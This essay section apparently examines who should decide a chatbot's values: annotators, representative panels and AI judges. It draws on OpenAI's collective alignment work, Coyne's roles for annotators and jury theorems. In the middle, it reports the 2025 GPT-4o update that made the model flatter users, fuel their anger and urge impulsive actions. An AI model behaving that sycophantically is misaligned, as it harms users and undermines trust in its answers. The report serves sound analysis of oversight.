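LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. The change OpenAI adopted mostly spelled out an existing rule, and OpenAI did not adopt the two that would have changed ChatGPT's behavior more. It also did not ask the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

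In January 2026 OpenAI published the criteria that participants had written and rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted Islamic context. The short version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and for this one it drops the request for Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

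Minority views can survive in the full version partly because of how it scores an answer. Each criterion the answer meets contributes:

average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated it

A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that one participant added and nobody else rated contributes 9 × 1 = 9 if that participant gave it a 9. Adding up the ratings would instead give 96 and 9. The formula still favors criteria with broad support, but it gives one person's view more relative weight than a simple sum would. The drawback is that a careless criterion benefits in the same way.

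To check the scores, OpenAI had 982 people, 297 of them new, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. The scores were a weak guide to individual preferences, since a given person preferred the higher-scored answer only a little over 60 percent of the time. They were a fair guide to the group's average ranking, which they matched on about 75 percent of pairs.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model.

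### Cost and depth

Representative panels can be relatively cheap. PRISM's wages came to roughly £10.50 a person, or under £16,000 for all 1,500, while Lambert calls a $500,000 contract for human preference data small. The lottery needed almost ten raters for every seat, so a panel of 1,000 drawn the same way would take about 9,600 people and some £100,000 in wages. Recruiting to the quotas from the start would take fewer people. Translation and finding people who don't use sites like Prolific would add to the cost.

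AI can also imitate a panel. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models invent several viewpoints for each demographic group in a country and combined them to predict the country's survey results. The predictions were 8 to 26 percent closer to the real results than an earlier method's. Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by population, partly because the errors were larger for the groups with the most weight. Correct weights help little if the AI is wrong about what the largest groups think, and finding those errors required surveys of real people.

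A more serious worry is that the judgments are shallow. OpenAI's participants considered each prompt in isolation, so they could support erotica, for example, without having to think about children who might get access to it. Members of a citizens' assembly hear from experts and talk with one another before deciding, and Kirk and colleagues note that group deliberation may produce different results from asking people one at a time. But the annotators companies already use don't deliberate either, and many work under tight time limits, so this worry is hardly a reason to prefer them. It is a better reason to give panels more time and fewer questions.

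### Whose public, and which minorities

A panel can only be representative of some stated population. Sana and colleagues chose US adults. OpenAI recruited worldwide, but about a third of its participants lived in the United States, compared with about 4 percent of the world's people. To match the world's population, OpenAI would have to count each American's answers about an eighth as much as it did. To match ChatGPT's users, it would need a different set of weights, and neither set would cover people who don't use ChatGPT but are affected by what it tells others. A company can't use statistics to choose among these populations, but it can at least say which one it means and publish results for more than one.

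Proportional panels also leave small groups with very little say. A community making up 2 percent of the population would get about three of the 145 seats and lose nearly every vote on which it disagreed with the majority. The average result can hide this completely. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows that a model can match overall opinion exactly while swapping the views of two equally sized groups.

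Reporting results for each group would expose such errors, though a group with only three panel members would be too small to give reliable results. A company could recruit extra people from small groups, analyze their answers separately, and use population weights only for the overall average. It could also exclude some protections from the vote, because more accurate sampling would not stop a majority from voting to have the chatbot mock a religious minority.

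Another option is to let users choose more of a chatbot's behavior, so that fewer questions need a single answer for everyone. OpenAI already lets users adjust ChatGPT's personality and says it might one day offer several defaults that reflect different values. That would help with tone or with how much moral advice a chatbot gives unprompted, but not where one user's choice affects other people, as when someone asks for political messages that exploit readers' fears.

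### The company's veto

OpenAI's refusal to allow more tailored political content is a good case for letting a company overrule its panel. The danger comes from millions of messages, each written to influence a particular voter. The participants judged single answers, so the survey gave them no way to consider that danger.

The same veto lets a company take the advice it likes and find reasons to refuse the rest. OpenAI says suggestions are less likely to succeed when they concern rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override all others. It did publish the data and some of its refusals, so outsiders can dispute its reasons. Before the next survey, it could also announce which questions participants will decide and which it will decide itself. Participants would then know whether they were voting or giving advice, and OpenAI could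 no longer make that choice after seeing the results.

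## What could entitle annotators to decide for others

Whether a company has to follow its annotators' judgments depends on why it asked for them. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to look at. A designer who thinks a label is wrong has no reason to keep it. Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they didn't know, such as what dose is safe or whether a community finds a joke offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are making a mistake, but they still decide how to act on it. Under the authority model, the annotators' decision gives the designers a reason to follow it even if they still disagree, because the annotators represent the people who will live with the result.

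A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept the decision-maker's right to make it. Under extension and evidence, the company still decides, so a chatbot's values are legitimate only if the company was entitled to choose them. Under authority, annotators make part of the decision, so they need their own entitlement.

### What each role requires

The roles call for different people, questions and checks. The table follows Coyne's analysis, except that the checks in its last two columns are an inference from it:

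| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers would | People who know the subject | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative group |
| What to ask | Does this fit company policy? | Is this true, given what you know? | Would people here object to this? | Should the chatbot do this? |
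| How to check | Compare labels with the designers' answers and with each other | Compare labels with each other | Compare the sample with the population | Confirm that the draw was fair |
| How to combine | Majority label | Majority label | Keep the percentages | A voting rule that the losers could accept |

Agreement among annotators is a useful check only if they are all aiming at the same answer. A majority label makes sense when disagreement is mostly error, but it discards the differences of opinion that a survey of community views is meant to record. When annotators have authority to decide for others, Coyne treats majority rule as a reasonable starting point, particularly if people who lose one vote have a fair chance of winning others.

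Suppose a user asks what a line in a famous song means, and the chatbot's answer repeats a slur from the line. A company wants to know whether the answer is offensive.

If a developer wants annotators to extend its policy to new cases, it asks them whether an answer fits that policy. Suppose its policy on slurs allows quoting them when the user has asked about them. An annotator who hates an answer that does this should still mark it acceptable. If eight out of ten annotators mark it unacceptable, the designers overrule them and perhaps rewrite the instructions.

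If the company wants evidence about community views, it can ask a sample of 100 people whether the answer offends them. If 40 say it does, the company should record 40 percent, not "inoffensive", because that is a lot of people to offend. It must then decide how much offense to accept for a useful explanation.

If the company has given the group authority, it asks members whether the chatbot should be allowed to answer this way. Some of the 40 may say yes, since the user asked. If 70 of the 100 say yes, the company allows the answer, even if its own staff would have preferred asterisks.

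### Roles that don't mix

Extension and authority are incompatible, because a company that selects people for agreeing with its staff, as OpenAI did in 2022, removes the independence that authority requires. Extension can be combined with evidence when designers want to follow the community's standards, since good evidence about those standards then also extends the designers' judgment. Courtroom juries arguably combine evidence with authority, since people accept their verdicts both because jurors tend to find the truth and because of how the court selected them.

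Coyne finds some confusion of roles at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022. OpenAI wanted annotators to match its researchers' preferences, which fits the extension role, but it also asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which fits the evidence role. Anthropic relied on its crowdworkers' own ideas of harm, then discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which mixed the researchers' judgments with the workers'. An instruction to reward "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers also leaves open whose standard of harm applies. If one annotator follows company policy and another follows their conscience, they may disagree without either being careless.

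The confusion can also mislead the public. A company might advertise its annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of the result. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because part of the blame for a harmful answer then seems to fall on people who never had the power to prevent it.

### When a majority is likely to be right

The evidence model can justify relying on ordinary annotators even if each of them is often wrong. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet gave the reason in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, with its reliability approaching 100 percent.

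With three voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If voters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, and a majority of 11 about 92 percent. But if each voter is right only 30 percent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 11 is right just 8 percent of the time.

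Annotators usually aren't independent, even if they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or used the same method tend to make the same mistakes. Hiring more crowdworkers with the same habits would not have corrected the preference at Anthropic for broken web addresses.

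Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out how much this matters. If every juror sees the same evidence, the jury's reliability can't rise above the chance that the evidence points to the truth, however many jurors there are. A company's labeling instructions can have the same effect. If q is the share of items on which the instructions point to the right answer, and M is the chance that a majority follows them correctly, then:

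chance that the majority is right = q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

Suppose the instructions point to the right answer on 80 percent of items, and each annotator follows them correctly five times out of six. One annotator is then right 70 percent of the time, the same as in Condorcet's case, but adding more of them helps much less:

| Annotators | Independent | Sharing the same instructions |
|---|---|---|
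| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

When the instructions mislead, adding annotators makes the majority vote less accurate. A single annotator gets 17 percent of the affected items right by misapplying the instructions, while a majority vote of 11 gets less than 1 percent right. A company that already has 11 annotators would gain more from having someone else write a second set of instructions than from hiring 90 more people. Asking the same AI judge 11 times has a similar limit, because every run shares the same training.

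Condorcet's theorem also requires a correct answer. Twenty lawyers can supply evidence about what a housing law says, but if they vote on whether a tenant should negotiate before complaining, the result may show only what lawyers tend to prefer. Someone who believes moral questions have correct answers could still apply the theorem to them, but they would need a reason to think annotators get such questions right more than half the time, and there is no agreed answer key to test that.

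### Whether a company can give annotators authority

Nobody thinks a single freelancer has a right to decide how a chatbot talks to millions of people. Coyne argues that a group could acquire such a right if it were a random or representative selection of the population and the company agreed to be bound by its decisions. Such a group would work like a small legislature. Some political philosophers argue for choosing legislators by lottery, and their arguments would support the group's claim to represent everyone else.

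An obvious objection is that annotators can hardly have authority over the designers they answer to. The designers create the process, write the questions and pay the annotators. The objection is stronger if the company can dismiss annotators at will.

Coyne replies that organizations often create bodies with power over themselves. Governments set up agencies that make decisions independently of them or even supervise them. A company could likewise choose the questions and the voting method, then not interfere.

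The reply shows that someone can hold authority over the organization that created their job, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about dismissal. Courts pay jurors, but a juror doesn't lose the day's pay for voting to acquit. Surge's contractors have no such security, and a panel would need it: a fixed term, pay that doesn't depend on the votes, and a public commitment, made before the result is known, to follow it. The company could still refuse to convene another panel the next year, so the panel's authority would depend on the company's continued consent unless a contract or law made it permanent.

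The company's consent also can't give annotators rights that the company never had. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that technology companies can strengthen accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to democratize the global governance of AI. A panel of US adults has a similar problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI could promise to obey the panel, but this wouldn't give users in Kenya a reason to accept the panel's decisions.

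### The testers who doubted GPT-4o

An episode at OpenAI shows the difference between influence and authority. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Experienced model designers at OpenAI tried the update before its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them as people who had "internalized the Model Spec" but also relied on judgment and taste. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

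The model generally did well on automated tests of its behavior, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' less favorable impressions, and it released the update because of the users' response. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it later called the release "the wrong call".

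The testers had some influence, since managers considered their doubts, but they had no authority to stop the release. They also fit the extension model better than the authority model, because OpenAI valued them for knowing how it wanted ChatGPT to behave, not for representing anyone. They had noticed a real problem, so their doubts deserved more weight as evidence.

Users also had influence, because OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training rewards. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If the users in the trial had held authority, they would apparently have approved the release. But liking an answer is different from deciding that a chatbot should flatter everyone. A panel with real authority would need to consider that decision, with examples of what flattery can do to someone who is angry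 or deluded.

OpenAI promised afterward to block releases based on qualitative signals, even when user tests look good. This gives the testers' evidence more weight, but it doesn't give them authority unless OpenAI also lets them decide whether to block a release.

### How much a list of principles leaves open

A company that wants only extension might hope to avoid these problems by writing clear principles for annotators to apply. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much such principles leave for annotators to decide, which they call "alignment discretion".

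Suppose a user complains of a headache, and one answer suggests an aspirin while the other suggests seeing a doctor. A principle of helpfulness may favor the aspirin, but a principle of referring people to experts favors the doctor, so the annotator has to decide which principle matters more. If at least one principle favors an answer and none opposes it, there is a consensus and the annotator needs no discretion. If no principle favors either answer, annotators can choose as they like.

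Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from Anthropic's public consultation and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favored. The answer pairs came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of crowdworker comparisons, and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar safety dataset. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Where there was a consensus, the human labels contradicted it 28.9 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14 to 20 percent of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

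The researchers call these contradictions arbitrary, which is too strong. Annotators may have cared about something missing from the 21 principles, or disagreed with how GPT-4o applied a principle such as "reject cruelty". GPT-4o's choices contradicted the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, but GPT-4o's judgments also determined what the consensus was.

When principles conflicted, people and AI judges prioritized different ones. The human labels in HH-RLHF most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. GPT-4o ranked 35 percent of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human labels, and DeepSeek-V3 ranked 53 percent that way. Two random rankings would differ on about half. Replacing people with an AI judge can therefore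 change a chatbot's values even if the company keeps the same list of principles.

AI judges also interpret the same rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models decide whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Fairly little individual disagreement can produce this result, since five judges who each independently gave the less common answer 13 percent of the time would also fail to be unanimous in half of the conversations. But for two rules, at least one judge dissented in more than 85 percent of conversations. One of these rules required answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to ordinary answers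 such as a cake recipe.

OpenAI's much more detailed Model Spec also leaves room for interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used three leading models to judge whether answers complied with the spec. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time. The test used requests designed to bring values into conflict, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

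Clearer instructions can help. He et al. told their judges how to interpret the rules, such as narrowly by the text or broadly by the purpose, much as lawyers interpret statutes. On the five most disputed rules, the judges generally disagreed most when they had no such guidance. But the company still has to choose the method of interpretation, and judges who all read a rule too broadly will make the same mistake.

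Judges also have some discretion, but they usually have to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn them. An annotator's choice has neither safeguard. Buyl and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for discretionary choices and letting people review them. This would slow labeling, but a company could start with the pairs where its principles conflict.

### The company's own claim to choose

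Companies could reply that they don't need anyone's permission to design a product. A newspaper chooses its editorial line without asking a representative panel, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. Coyne takes this argument seriously. Companies own their models, their reputations depend on the models' answers, and they may have an interest in free speech. Leaving decisions with companies also makes it clear whom to blame when a decision causes harm.

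Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI and argues that the case for doing so is weak. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, answer that many such skeptical arguments sound plausible but rest on misconceptions, and they identify eight of these misconceptions.

Much of the company's case depends on whether users can leave. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows how competition could serve users even if no company shares their interests. Suppose a doctor consults models made by two drug companies. Drug A is worth 6 points to the patient and drug B is worth 5. Company A's model rates the drugs 8 and 3, while company B's rates them 4 and 7. The ratings average 6 and 5, so the two biases cancel out.

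Averaging cancels out biases only if they point in different directions. If both companies also profit when doctors prescribe any drug instead of exercise, averaging won't remove that bias. Chatbot companies also share an interest in keeping users happy enough to return. In the GPT-4o trial, users seemed to like the version that OpenAI had to withdraw, so competition for users might push every company toward flattery.

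Switching to another model gives users some choice of values. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 models on requests that forced a choice between values. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and the OpenAI and Grok models favored efficiency. But Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly gave the same advice on the everyday dilemmas they tested, so someone who wants different advice about a family argument may not get it by switching.

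The company's claim is weaker still because a few companies make the most widely used chatbots. A small newspaper that ignores one side of an election harms its readers a little, but a chatbot with ChatGPT's reach can affect the election. Many people also use whichever chatbot their employer or school has chosen. Others never use a chatbot but are affected by what one tells their landlord or doctor, and they can't opt out by canceling a subscription.

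The company's claim is therefore strong for matters such as a cheerful or formal tone, and much weaker for political questions. Coyne would give a representative group authority over whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that the decision to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy. One danger of the authority model is that a majority could vote to have the chatbot withhold a fact. Coyne allows for limits on a panel's discretion, and a sensible limit would be a rule against hiding well-established facts.

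### Which role fits each group

None of the groups that companies have used so far clearly meets both conditions for authority. These are the roles that fit them best:

| Group | Best fit |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's labelers in 2022 | They extended the researchers' judgment, since the researchers tested them for agreement and settled their difficult cases. |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 | They supplied evidence, because the company largely let them decide what was helpful or harmful. |
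| Google's experts on unsafe ads | They extended Google's judgment by applying its advertising policy to confusing cases. |
| xAI's tutors | Specialists supply evidence about subjects such as finance, while tutors who shape Grok's personality extend the company's taste. |
| GlobalLogic's raters | They mainly extended Google's judgment, because even those with doctorates had to follow its guidelines on subjects they didn't know. |
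| Professionals hired through Mercor and Surge | They supply evidence when they correct facts, but nobody has given them authority over the opinions they write into rubrics. |
| Clinicians working with OpenAI | They supply evidence about illness and risk, and extend OpenAI's judgment when they apply its guide to emotional reliance. |
| Sama's workers in Nairobi | They extended OpenAI's judgment by sorting passages into its categories, even when they had questions that nobody answered. |
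| Annotators under China's safety rules | They extend the state's judgment as well as the company's. |
| ChatGPT users who click on ratings | They supply evidence about what pleases them at that moment. |
| Participants in OpenAI's public consultation | They supplied evidence about public views, because OpenAI kept the right to reject their proposals. |
| The panel drawn by lottery from PRISM | It came closest to authority in how researchers selected it, but no company had agreed to follow it. |
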